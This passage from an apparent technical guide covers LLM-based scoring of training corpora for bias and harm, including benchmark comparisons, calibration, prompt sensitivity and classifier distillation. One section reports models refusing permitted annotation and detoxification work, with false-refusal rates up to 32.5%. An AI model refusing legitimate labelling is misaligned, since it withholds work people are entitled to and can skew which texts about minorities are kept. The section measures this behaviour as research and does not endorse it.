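The first ratio is high if the word appears more often with this group than with other groups in its class. The second is high if the sentences containing both the word and the group tend to have the regard in question. The shares of the three labels add up to 1, so their average is one third and the second ratio is three times the share with that label. Suppose, with invented figures, that "supremacist" occurs eight times as often with "white" as with the average group, and that 80% of those sentences are negative.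 The two ratios are 8 and 2.4, so the score is 2.4. A common but neutral word would score low.

By this measure, the top negative words for Arabs include "terrorist" and "bomb", and the top positive ones include "generosity" and "hospitality". The team also compared the results for 53 nationalities with SeeGULL, a published collection of stereotypes. They found more of the listed stereotypes with the combined score than by counting. At best, the top 500 words included 47% of them with the combined score, compared with 25% with counting.

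The words associated with negative regard for Black people suggest a flaw in the regard prompt. They include "fatally", "cops", "breathe" and "misconduct", which look like words from reports of police killings. The model seems to have labelled some sentences as negative because they describe Black people as victims of something terrible. The prompt's definition of negative regard doesn't explicitly exclude being a victim, and adding a sentence that does might help.

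Udagawa and colleagues then removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about any group. The probability of "supremacist" appearing in a sentence about white people fell to 19% of its previous value. The probability of "terrorist" appearing in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46% of its previous value, while "generosity" and "hospitality" became slightly more common. The method filters sentences by their regard for a group, not by the words they contain, so it keeps a sentence saying that not every white person is racist.

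If 20% of the sentences about a group are negative, a developer would have to delete about 96% of the negative ones to reach the 1% limit, including accurate reports of hate crimes. Removing sentences from web pages would also leave gaps in the documents. The team did not face this problem because it worked on separate sentences. It did not train a model on the balanced text, so any benefit to the model is untested.

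Keywords also limit what the method can find. The list has none for age, marital status or political belief. Görge and colleagues, whose method also starts from word lists, point out that these lists can miss a group that the writer names only by an insult. Such lists can also miss a stereotype spread over two sentences, such as "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers."

### Asking which groups a text targets

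A developer who wants to find prejudiced texts rather than measure balance can ask the model which groups a text is biased against. Majumdar and colleagues do this and allow several answers. Their prompt is a policy with one category for each of nine demographic axes: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. A tenth category is for safe text. They chose the axes to match anti-discrimination law, although only some jurisdictions protect the last two.

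For each of the nine axes, the policy lists what counts as bias and what is safe. Bias includes toxic or hateful text about the group and stereotypes that give it simple traits, good or bad. Text is safe if it contradicts a common stereotype, or if it discusses, questions or challenges prejudice. These rules would classify both Reddit comments correctly. The model must answer only with category codes, so a developer gets no explanation. The codes also don't indicate severity, so a mild generalisation about old people gets the same code as a call to harm them.

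In the gender category, the policy lists "The woman is physically strong" as safe and "The woman is cooking" as a stereotype. The second label is hard to defend because nothing is wrong with the sentence itself. The sentence would be a problem only if the corpus rarely showed women doing anything else, which the model cannot determine from one text. A filter that followed this instruction would delete ordinary sentences about women from corpora that already mention women less often than men.

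The boundaries between axes can also cause errors. In the labels that Majumdar and colleagues used for testing, bias against Arabs counts as racial, bias against Mexicans as national, and bias against Jewish people as both racial and religious. The prompt doesn't include these rules, so a model could recognise the prejudice and still name the wrong axis. This does little harm if the developer only wants to remove biased texts, but it matters more in an audit that reports how much of the bias is religious.

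### How well the models detected bias

To test the approach, Majumdar and colleagues took 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets:

- stereotypes: BBQ, CrowS-Pairs, RedditBias, StereoSet and WinoQueer
- hateful or toxic text: HateXplain, ImplicitHate, SBIC and ToxiGen
- links between gender and occupation: BEC-Pro, WinoBias and Winogender

About 70% of the texts are biased, and roughly 12% of those target more than one axis. The researchers used 47% of the texts for testing and the rest to train classifiers and supply examples for prompts. They compared five prompted models with six smaller fine-tuned classifiers. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

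The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well some of them separated biased from unbiased texts. The first row is a calculation for comparison, assuming that 70% of the texts are biased.

| Model | Set-up | F1 | Unbiased texts wrongly flagged | Biased texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always answers "biased" | 82.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompt only | 68.9 | 18% | 44% |
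| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 83.7 | 69% | 11% |
| GLM-4 9B | Prompt only | 83.7 | 77% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Prompt only | 82.2 | 69% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt only | 83.4 | 53% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt with ten examples | 88.8 | 56% | 5% |
| RoBERTa-base | Fine-tuned | 92.0 | 33% | 5% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Fine-tuned | 93.8 | 23% | 5% |

The F1 scores look much better than they are. If 70% of the texts are biased, a program that always answered "biased" would have a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 82. The four general models scored between 82 and 84 with the prompt alone. The benchmark's error rates also imply that closer to 74% of the test texts were biased. At that share, always answering "biased" would score 85, higher than any of the models scored without examples.

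Adding ten examples similar to the text raised Llama 3.1 70B to 88.8, but it still wrongly flagged 56% of the unbiased texts. DeBERTa-v2-XL, a much smaller classifier, reached 93.8 and wrongly flagged 23%. Both would flag a smaller share of a real corpus, because most web pages are easier to classify than the benchmark's unbiased texts, many of which mention the same groups as the biased ones. But a bias filter should keep pages that discuss race or religion without prejudice, and losing nearly a quarter of them would be a serious problem.

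The fine-tuned classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on the same twelve datasets that Majumdar and colleagues tested them on. The researchers removed test texts that closely resembled training texts, but each dataset still has its own style. CrowS-Pairs, ImplicitHate and SBIC contributed no unbiased texts, so a classifier could do well on them just by recognising the source. DeBERTa-v2-XL's perfect score on BEC-Pro may mean that it learned the dataset's sentence patterns and not much about gender bias.

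Görge and colleagues tested classifiers on the StereoSet benchmark and on 134 sentences from their sample of typical training data. ALBERT-V2, whose training data included StereoSet, was 93.4% accurate on StereoSet but only 58.2% accurate on the sampled sentences. Their own prompted classifier, which used Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 93.4% to 68.7%. They had deliberately included sentences on which models disagreed, so the second test was harder than a random sample would have been. Even so, accuracy will probably be much lower on a real corpus than on a benchmark, especially for a classifier trained on the benchmark's own data.

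Llama Guard 3 had the fewest false positives of any model in the table but missed 44% of the biased texts. It did well on hateful text, with an F1 of 90 on HateXplain, but scored zero or close to zero on the three datasets about gender and occupation. The low scores are partly because the model is built to detect unsafe content, and a sentence that links a woman with a typically female job is not unsafe. One could argue that the model is right not to flag such a sentence and that gender imbalance should be measured across the corpus.

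Its score of 17 on BBQ is harder to excuse. One story in that dataset is about a Sikh man and a Muslim man at a party, and it ends with the claim that the Muslim man probably harassed a woman. Guard models seem poorly suited to detecting prejudice expressed without insults or threats.

### Unequal detection across groups

A filter can do well on average and still miss most of the bias against one group. Majumdar and colleagues therefore measured the gap between each model's highest and lowest miss rates across types of bias. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was 43 percentage points with the prompt alone and 27 with ten examples. For DeBERTa-v2-XL, it was 21 points. Bias based on nationality or physical appearance was consistently harder to detect. Nationality may be harder partly because its boundary with race is disputed.

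Texts that target two groups at once were harder to detect, especially for the fine-tuned classifiers. When a text was biased on both gender and race, DeBERTa-v2-XL's miss rate was up to 31 points higher than when only one of the two was involved. For Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with ten examples, the difference was only 9 points. For gender and sexual orientation, the differences were 28 and 16 points. The prompted model was therefore more consistent on these combinations, though it did worse overall. The training data contained relatively few such texts, and Majumdar and colleagues say that this shortage also limits what they can conclude.

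They measured these gaps between axes but not between the groups within each axis. A model could detect racial bias well on average while missing most of the bias against one ethnic group, and the figures for race as a whole would not show it.

### Asking for features instead of a verdict

A prompt that asks whether a sentence is a stereotype leaves the definition of a stereotype to the model. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) instead asks the model whether the sentence names a social group, whether it refers to the whole group or one member, and whether the behaviour is a lasting trait or something that happened once. "She is female and can't drive in the rain" is a weaker stereotype than "Women can't drive in the rain" because it describes one person rather than making a lasting claim about all women.

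A formula fitted to human rankings of stereotypes turns the answers into a score. A reviewer can check this score more easily than a verdict alone, because they can see from the answers which feature the model got wrong. A developer can also adjust the score's threshold, whereas the policy of Majumdar and colleagues has no threshold to adjust.

In their later pipeline, Görge and colleagues use both kinds of prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B first flags possible stereotypes, and Llama 3.3 70B identifies the features of the flagged sentences. Adding the second step raised accuracy on the 134 difficult sentences from 68.7% to 79.9%. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because they used the threshold that worked best on those same sentences. When they checked 150 other sentences that the first step had flagged, precision was still only 62% at the best threshold.

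The method often fails on negated stereotypes. A sentence denying that women are bad drivers names a group and a lasting trait, just as the stereotype does. Görge and colleagues left negation and irony out of their list of features to avoid relying on interpretation. But when a text quotes prejudice, the most important thing to know may be whether the writer endorses it. Adding a question about endorsement would probably be worth the loss of objectivity.

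### A different prompt for each text

How well a model detects bias depends heavily on what the prompt contains, and the best contents vary from text to text. *Adaptive Prompting* (Spliethöver, Knebler and colleagues, 2025) tested five additions to a basic prompt: a definition of bias, a persona, a list of bias types that might be present, reasoning steps, and worked examples. The examples could be chosen in three ways or left out, and each of the other four additions could be included or left out, giving 2⁴ × 4 = 64 possible prompts.

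On StereoSet, Llama 3 70B scored 0.817 with the best of the 64 prompt combinations and 0.483 with the worst, which is slightly below random guessing. The score is F1 averaged over the biased and unbiased classes, so always answering "biased" would score badly. Adding only a definition to the basic prompt raised the score from 0.575 to 0.637, while adding only a persona lowered it to 0.539. Using every addition at once did not give the best score, because some additions worked badly together. No single combination was best for every model and dataset.

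Spliethöver and colleagues therefore trained a small model to choose a prompt for each text. They ran all 64 prompts on labelled texts and recorded which ones gave the right answer. The small model learned to predict from a text which prompt was most likely to succeed, and the large model then used that prompt. This raised the score for Llama 3 on StereoSet to 0.853. The gain was much smaller on SBIC, from 0.831 to 0.842. On a third dataset, CobraFrames, the small model seems to have learned little about which prompt suited which text.

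To score a training corpus, adaptive prompting needs labelled texts that resemble the corpus, because a small model trained to choose prompts on one dataset chose less well on another. The large model must also process each of those texts 64 times before the small model can be trained. A developer who has such labels could train a classifier on them directly and avoid running the large model on the corpus. On StereoSet, a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier scored 0.781, lower than Llama 3 with adaptive prompting but higher than most of the fixed prompts achieved with any of the three large models.

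## Turning the model's answers into reliable scores

A scoring prompt produces text, but filtering requires one number for each document. Suppose a web page contains a 5,000-word history of a small town that describes a murder in 1911. A program splits the page into ten 500-word pieces, inserts each piece into the scoring prompt and sends it to the model. On the scale from 0 to 5 that Maini and colleagues use, the model might return {"score": 0, "reason": "none"} for a piece, and the program extracts the score. Nine pieces score 0 or 1, and the piece about the murder scores 4. The program keeps the highest score, so with a threshold of 4, the page counts as harmful.

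Each of these steps can cause errors that have nothing to do with the rubric.

### A digit or a probability

Reading a written digit is the simplest way to get a score. The alternative uses the probabilities behind the answer. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt asks whether a text is harmful and allows only yes or no, the score is:

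score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" leaves out any probability that went to other tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. A developer can set a threshold anywhere on this scale, whereas digits from 0 to 5 allow only five cut-offs. A developer can also combine the two methods by multiplying each digit by its probability and adding the results. If the digits 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the weighted score is 3.1.

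A rubric score measures severity, while p(yes) measures how strongly the model favours answering "yes". A page with one mild insult might score 2 out of 5 for severity but close to 1 on the question of whether it contains an insult. Some companies also don't provide the probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared 13 models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and could not get probabilities for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini.

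### What calibration means

A probability score is calibrated if it matches how often the answer is true. Among texts that score 0.80, 80% should be harmful. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest calibration error, 0.368. OLMo 2 7B had an error of only 0.127 but missed 54% of the harmful texts, so a well-calibrated model can still be a poor filter.

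Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfidence. It divides the logarithm of the odds, log(p(yes) / p(no)), by a number T fitted on labelled texts. For example, if T is 3, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.79. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error in Hu's tests by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But it doesn't change the order of the texts or move any score across 0.5, so it doesn't correct any of the model's wrong answers.

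A calibrated score also depends on the base rate. If a developer fits T on a set of texts, half of them harmful, a score of 0.79 means the odds that a text is harmful are about 3.7 to 1. In a corpus where 4% of documents are harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of 24, and the probability is about 13%. This assumes that the harmful and harmless documents otherwise resemble those used to fit T.

A developer can convert each severity digit into a probability by having people review a sample of the pages that received it. If they judge 30% of the sampled pages with a 4 to be harmful, a page with a 4 has about a 30% chance of being harmful.

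Some prompts ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Hu found these stated confidences better calibrated than the token probabilities for every model, though coarser. However, asking for confidence can change the answer. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets, and asking for confidence raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. The stated confidence also predicted whether a model would repeat its answer better than it predicted whether people agreed with that answer.

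### Answers that a program cannot read

Many prompts ask for JSON, a format with fixed punctuation that programs can read. In early tests by Maini and colleagues, the Llama models got the format wrong about 25% of the time. A program that treated unreadable answers as a score of 0 would have let about a quarter of the pages through unexamined.

The team solved this by writing the start of the JSON answer and having the model complete it. The model could then reason only in the few words of the "reason" field, which comes after the score in the published format. A language model writes its answer in order, so a reason given after the score cannot improve that score. The reason could come first without making the answer longer. The prompt that Arnett and colleagues use also puts each score before its explanation, although the explanation for one category can still influence the scores for later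 ones.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) let their three models reply in a sentence, such as "yes, the text is toxic", and used GPT-4o mini to extract the label. This leaves room for reasoning but requires two model calls per text.

Switching on a model's reasoning mode doesn't guarantee that it will reason. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5, set to medium reasoning effort and told to answer only yes or no, returned no reasoning.

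Formatting errors were rare in more recent tests. Hu could not read 2 of 8,388 answers, and Reiter and colleagues found one unusable answer in 756,000. Both tests included Llama 3.1 8B. They used mostly short texts and simple answer formats, so developers should still count formatting errors on whole web pages.

### Models that score too high

The Llama models that Maini and colleagues tested often scored harmless pages as unsafe. The article on robotic sunglasses, for example, got a 4 for self-harm and radiation. A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to a rainfall forecast for a valley in western Canada, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity". The team noticed these false alarms after the formatting fix had left the models little room for reasoning, but it did not test whether the fix caused them.

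Llama 3.1 8B had the same tendency in Hu's tests, where it flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek had trained a version of the model to reason before answering, and that version flagged 17% of the harmless texts and missed 21% of the harmful ones. This suggests that reasoning helps, although the additional training may also have changed the model in other ways.

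The order of the options may also have contributed. In Hu's prompt, option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag", so a model that tends to choose the first option would flag too much. But order can't be the whole explanation, because the same model wrongly flagged 69% of unbiased texts in tests by Majumdar and colleagues, whose prompt asks for category codes instead.

If a model scores harmless texts too high, a developer with probability scores can raise the threshold for flagging a text. This works if harmful texts still tend to score higher than harmless ones. Digit scores leave less room to adjust the threshold, since no threshold can separate a text about sunglasses from a page of racial slurs if both score a 4.

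### Long pages and false alarms

Keeping the highest score makes sense if one dangerous passage is enough to make a page harmful. It also gives a long page more chances to trigger a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of ten pieces is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

A harmless document of 50 pieces would be wrongly flagged almost 40% of the time. Suppose that 4% of pages are harmful and the filter catches all of them. Its precision would be 81% with a false positive rate of 1%, but only 30% with the 9.6% rate for ten-piece pages. Keeping the rate for ten-piece pages at 1% would require the model to wrongly flag only about one piece in a thousand.

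Errors on the same page tend to occur together, because a crime report, for example, can cause errors in several places. So the actual false-alarm rate for ten pieces is below 9.6%, but probably still well above 1%. Taking the higher score from two classifiers, as Maini and colleagues do, adds false alarms in the same way. They report that the combination over-predicts harm on pages whose true score is 0.

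Averaging the pieces' scores would avoid the problem but would hide a short set of bomb-making instructions in a long, otherwise harmless page. A developer could instead send each flagged piece back to the model with the text around it. Many current models can read a whole page at once, which also keeps a quotation together with the writer's reply to it. Either way, the developer should choose the threshold using final scores for whole pages. Mendu and colleagues chose their threshold for Perspective this way, so the threshold allowed for the extra false alarms at the page lengths in their sample.

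### One prompt on four models

Mendu and colleagues tested their Topical and Toxic Prompt with four models on the web pages their experts had labelled. The table shows how well each model identified toxic pages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled version | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

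Recall fell much more than precision. The other models mostly failed by missing toxic pages, so a developer who checked only the flagged pages might not notice the problem.

The team expected the drop because it had tuned the prompt on GPT-4o. The test also favoured GPT-4o because the team had used that model to find candidate pages, and so probably included few toxic pages that GPT-4o could not recognise. The recall of 3% is so low that a formatting problem may be partly responsible. Recall would also be very low if the R1 model's answers did not fit the expected format and the program counted them as safe.

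Reiter and colleagues found large differences between models, even though they had not tuned their prompts to any one of them. On the same tweets, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% as hate speech, while GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%. A developer who replaces one model with another, even a better one, should assume that the scores have changed.

### Whether examples help

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a few labelled examples to a scoring prompt helps, although doing so is standard advice. Arnett and colleagues found that examples did not bring the models' scores closer to the human scores and tended to make them too high. They published results for two passages from old newspapers. One reports a fight in a grocery store between Native American men and white townspeople, and the other describes how Black and white people divided work in the South. The table shows each model's total score across the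 six categories. The human total was 2 for each passage.

| Passage | Model | No examples | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery store | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Grocery store | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grocery store | Claude 3 Haiku | refused | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Work in the South | Llama 3.1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Work in the South | GPT-3.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Work in the South | Claude 3 Haiku | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

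The second passage supports the team's conclusion for Llama and GPT-3.5, but the first doesn't, because Llama's total was far too high with or without examples and GPT-3.5's fell when examples were added. The human labels are also uncertain, since the grocery-store passage is scored 2 for origin bias in this comparison but 0 in the team's published annotations. The team could hardly have measured a moderate effect with only about 15 labelled passages.

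Majumdar and colleagues tested prompts containing labelled examples on thousands of texts. For each text, a program retrieved the five most similar labelled texts and added them to the prompt. F1 rose for all five models. Llama 3.1 70B missed 4.6% of biased texts, down from 15.3%, and GLM-4 9B named exactly the right set of targeted groups for 77% of texts, up from 37%. Using ten examples instead of five improved the results little.

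The two results conflict less than they seem to. With five examples, Llama 3.1 70B also wrongly flagged 58.1% of unbiased texts, up from 52.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 75.2%, up from 68.6%. Both models flagged text more readily, which is the problem Arnett and colleagues reported. F1 rewards this tendency on a benchmark where most texts are biased, but false alarms matter much more in a corpus of mostly harmless text. The retrieved examples may have encouraged flagging, since most of the texts available for retrieval were also biased.

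Qwen 2.5 72B did not follow this pattern. Its false positives fell from 68.7% to 55.1%, and it also missed fewer biased texts, so examples can improve a model's judgments. Retrieved examples come from the same datasets as the test texts and show how those texts are labeled, including rules that the prompt leaves out. Majumdar and colleagues found that retrieved examples worked better than random ones. Mendu and colleagues also report that examples and instructions to reason step by step improved their prompt. A developer who adds examples should include harmless texts that look dangerous, and should measure false positives separately from F1.

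### Rewording and repeating the prompt

Getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is right. Reiter and colleagues ran each prompt three times and varied the task in 12 reasonable ways. They changed whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together or separately, which came first, whether it was given one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Median agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 between repeated runs, 0.76 between versions of the task and 0.54 with the majority of human annotators.

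The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and task design. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. For hate speech, it raised the share in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all of them. People are also sensitive to task design, but in this comparison the models' estimates varied about twice as much as the human ones.

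The choice of task design and model adds uncertainty to estimates of how much of a corpus is harmful. For a sample of 3,000 tweets, the estimated share of offensive ones has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.5 percentage points from sampling alone. Including the choice of task design and model widens that margin to 12.8 points, and the equivalent margin for hate speech is 17.7 points. The estimate that 2.1 to 4.1% of web pages are toxic depends on labels from a single prompt, and another reasonable prompt might give a very different figure.

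Changing the definition in a prompt can affect a model's labels far more than paraphrasing the prompt. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) compared the two using texts that might describe a protest. Claude Sonnet changed 5.0% of its labels when the researchers repeated the prompt, 12.0% when they paraphrased it and 47.1% when they gave a different definition of protest. They deliberately included borderline texts, so the effect on ordinary pages would probably be smaller. Still, a developer with limited time should settle the definition before refining the wording.

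Some texts will get unstable scores under any prompt. Brown and colleagues found that disagreement among human annotators was by far the best predictor of whether a model would disagree with any one of them, ahead of the choice of model or prompt.

### Refusals

A model may refuse to process offensive text because it mistakes the task for a request to produce such text. Claude 3 Haiku refused to score the grocery-store passage without an example but scored it once the prompt included one. Hu and Reiter and colleagues report very low failure rates, which suggests that refusals are now rare when the model only has to give a label.

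Refusals are more common when a model has to rewrite the text, as some pipelines require after scoring. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to remove the toxicity from hateful or offensive English texts. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset. They were highest on HateXplain, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's many names for social groups. If refusals to score follow the same pattern, discarding the refused documents would remove text about minorities, and counting them as safe would let hate speech through.

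A model's refusal can even end up in the corpus. Arnett and colleagues published one violent text from their data, an oath to exterminate Protestants, that breaks off with "I can't fulfill that request" and an offer of other help. The sentence probably came from a model that had processed the text earlier, perhaps to correct scanning errors.

### Checking a prompt before use

A developer can find most of these problems with a few hundred labelled documents and a day or two of work:

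1. Collect whole documents from the corpus. Draw some at random and search for others that are likely to be harmful, including news reports and other harmless pages on the same subjects. Have at least two people label them without seeing the model's scores, and keep some aside for the final test.
2. Run the prompt on the exact model and settings planned for the full job. Count unreadable answers and refusals, and read them. Never record them as a score of 0.
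3. Score a blank document and one containing only the word "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that many guard models confidently called a blank input safe, and that this single word could make them confidently predict "unsafe".
4. Record false positives and misses separately, for short and long documents. If the model wrongly flags none of 300 random harmless pages, the true rate is probably below 1%.
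5. Repeat the run, then paraphrase the prompt, reverse the order of the answers, and add or remove the examples. If these changes alter many more labels than repetition does, read the affected documents and clarify the definition.
6. Choose the threshold from the final scores, after combining any pieces or classifiers, and check it on the documents kept aside.
7. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the type of document changes.

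## Training small classifiers to score a whole corpus

A prompt that passes these checks may still be too slow to run on a whole corpus. Arnett and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B took 3.43 hours to annotate 100,000 texts on a single NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in AI data centres. Celadon, the small classifier they trained on Llama's labels, took 5 minutes. At these rates, a billion texts would take Llama about 3.9 years and Celadon about 35 days.

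| | 100,000 texts, one GPU | 1 billion texts, one GPU | 1 billion texts, 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.43 hours | 34,300 hours (3.9 years) | 14 days |
| Celadon | 5 minutes | 833 hours (35 days) | 8 hours |

Part of the difference comes from the prompt, which required Llama to write an explanation for every category. Llama would run faster if it only had to output a single digit. Other models fall between the two in compute. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to label 18 properties of a document, including its safety. It needs 10.3 H100-hours per million documents, or 10,300 per billion.

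These hours matter most relative to training time. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* scored 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 GPU-hours, using the classifier that Maini and colleagues released. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion of those tokens, about 500 million documents, took 6,300 GPU-hours. At the speed in the table, Llama would have needed about 17,000 GPU-hours to score those 500 million documents, nearly three times as many as training took.

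### The recipe

The small model is called the student, and the prompted model that supplies its labels is the teacher. Training a student takes six steps:

1. Sample documents from the corpus. Mendu and colleagues took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The sample should include the odd material too, such as source code and product lists, because a student may misjudge kinds of text it has never seen.
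2. Test several teachers on human labels, then have the best one label the sample. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes such a test for chatbot prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B won with an F1 of only 0.517, averaged over the categories. A smaller version largely failed to output the labels for self-harm and sensitive information, so its student would have had few examples of either.
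3. Rebalance the labelled documents, because harmful ones are rare. A developer can drop some harmless documents, add harmful ones from elsewhere, or make mistakes on the rare classes count for more during training.
4. Train the student. The usual starting point is a small language model that already turns text into a list of numbers. The developer adds a final layer, called a head, that turns those numbers into labels. Maini and colleagues trained the head alone first in their larger models, because its random starting values can distort what the rest of the model has learned.
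5. Choose the threshold on documents in their natural proportions. Harmful documents are more common in a rebalanced set than in the corpus, so the student's scores will be too high.
6. Test the student on documents that people have labelled, again in their natural proportions.

Some documents may get no label in step 2. Idahl and colleagues used commercial models as teachers, and the providers' content filters sometimes blocked problematic documents, so the team labelled a small set by hand. Without those labels, the student would have been trained on too few of the documents it was most important to detect.

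### Three classifiers compared

| | HarmFormer | Celadon | Classifier by Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-4 Omni | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Starting model | Longformer, 149 million parameters | DeBERTa-v3-small, about 140 million parameters | gte-base or gte-large, two models for representing text as numbers |
| Training texts | 253,000 web pages | 640,808 passages, mostly from old books and newspapers | 10,000 or 39,000, mostly web pages |
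| Output | Safe, topical or toxic for each of five harms | 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions | One score from 0 to 5 |
| Treatment of rare classes | Fewer safe pages | Fewer texts that score 0 throughout; errors weighted by class | 9,000 toxic texts added; unsafe texts weighted up to 100 times |

HarmFormer has five heads, one for each harm, and each head chooses among three labels, so a single pass through the model labels a page for all five harms. Doubling the model's input limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 from 0.83 to 0.85, perhaps because harmful passages often come late in a page. Maini and colleagues instead split a long page into pieces and keep the highest score, which adds false alarms.

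The Celadon classifier has five heads, each of which scores text from 0 to 3 for one category. Llama had labelled 2 million texts for training, most of them harmless, so Arnett and colleagues kept only as many texts that scored 0 in every category as texts that scored above 0 in at least one. This helped mainly with violence, where 36% of the training texts then scored above 0. For bias against disabled people, the share was still only 2%, and about one text in a thousand (roughly 640 in all) scored 3.

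A classifier that always answered 0 for disability would be right on 98% of those training texts. Celadon's accuracy for disability on its test set is 98.5%, and Arnett and colleagues warn that such figures are misleading. On a measure that adjusts for the uneven spread of scores, Celadon gets 70% for disability and 71 to 75% for the other dimensions.

The team also weighted mistakes during training. It recalculated the weight of each class from the number of errors, counting both the texts that Celadon wrongly put in the class and those it wrongly left out:

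weight = number of classes × log(1 + errors in the class) / Σ log(1 + errors in each class)

If scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 had 9,999, 999, 999 and 99 errors (invented figures), the weights would be 1.33, 1, 1 and 0.67, so a text that should score 0 would count twice as much as one that should score 3. The formula gives more weight to classes with more errors, and a class with few texts can't have many errors. This seems a poor way to find rare harms, but it fits the team's wish to keep scarce historical text. When Celadon is wrong, its score is most often one level too low.

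Maini and colleagues did the opposite. They increased the penalty for mistakes on any text scoring above 0, multiplying it by 100 in their larger models. In theory, this multiplies the classifier's odds for "unsafe" by the same factor. A page with a 1% chance of being unsafe has odds of 1 to 99. The weighting raises them to 100 to 99, so the classifier gives a probability of about 50%.

The size of the classifier's training set is uncertain because Maini and colleagues give it as 10,000 in their abstract but list 39,000 texts in an appendix. Of these, 30,000 are FineWeb pages. The rest are toxic texts, 3,000 each from the forum 4chan, Jigsaw's collection of comments, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hate speech.

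*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audited the released classifier's scores on another corpus and confirmed only 2.7% of the pages in the most severe class. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave a lower score to 85% of the pages that the classifier had scored 3 and to 98% of those it had scored 4. The weighting may explain some of this disagreement. The corpus also contained source code and domain records, which are probably scarce in the classifier's training data, and Claude may be more lenient than GPT-4o-mini.

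The persona team could tolerate so many false alarms because it added short moral reflections to the flagged pages and deleted nothing from its main models' training data. A developer who deletes flagged pages would lose much harmless text. The audit covered only pages that scored 3 or more, so the number of harmful pages the classifier missed is unknown.

### What the student inherits

A student classifier learns from the teacher model's labels, without access to the rubric. If the teacher consistently misapplies the rubric, the student will learn the same mistake.

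GPT-4 Omni's errors can pass to HarmFormer, which is trained on its labels. For example, GPT-4 Omni often labels news reports of hateful events as toxic, although the rubric by Mendu and colleagues classifies them as topical. HarmFormer can learn from these labels that a page quoting an insult is toxic, and then flag reports that GPT-4 Omni had labelled correctly.

HarmFormer's test results probably understate this problem. GPT-4 Omni also labelled the test pages, so if both models wrongly label a news report toxic, the test counts HarmFormer's answer as correct. Even on this lenient test, HarmFormer has an F1 of only 0.51 for toxic pages in the hate and violence category, where it finds 44% of the pages that GPT-4 Omni labelled toxic.

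A student model can also closely match its teacher's labels when those labels are unreliable. For self-inflicted harm, 88% of the pages that HarmFormer labeled toxic had the same label from GPT-4 Omni, but experts agreed with only 59% of GPT-4 Omni's toxic labels in that category. If HarmFormer copies right and wrong labels equally well, only about half of its flags would be correct (0.88 × 0.59 = 0.52). The expert test contained just 12 toxic pages of this kind, so the true share could be quite different.

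Agreement with the teacher therefore says little about accuracy unless the teacher's own accuracy is known. Suppose that a teacher's yes-or-no labels are right 80% of the time and a student agrees with 85% of them. If their errors are unrelated, the student is right when both are right or when it departs from a wrong label:

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%

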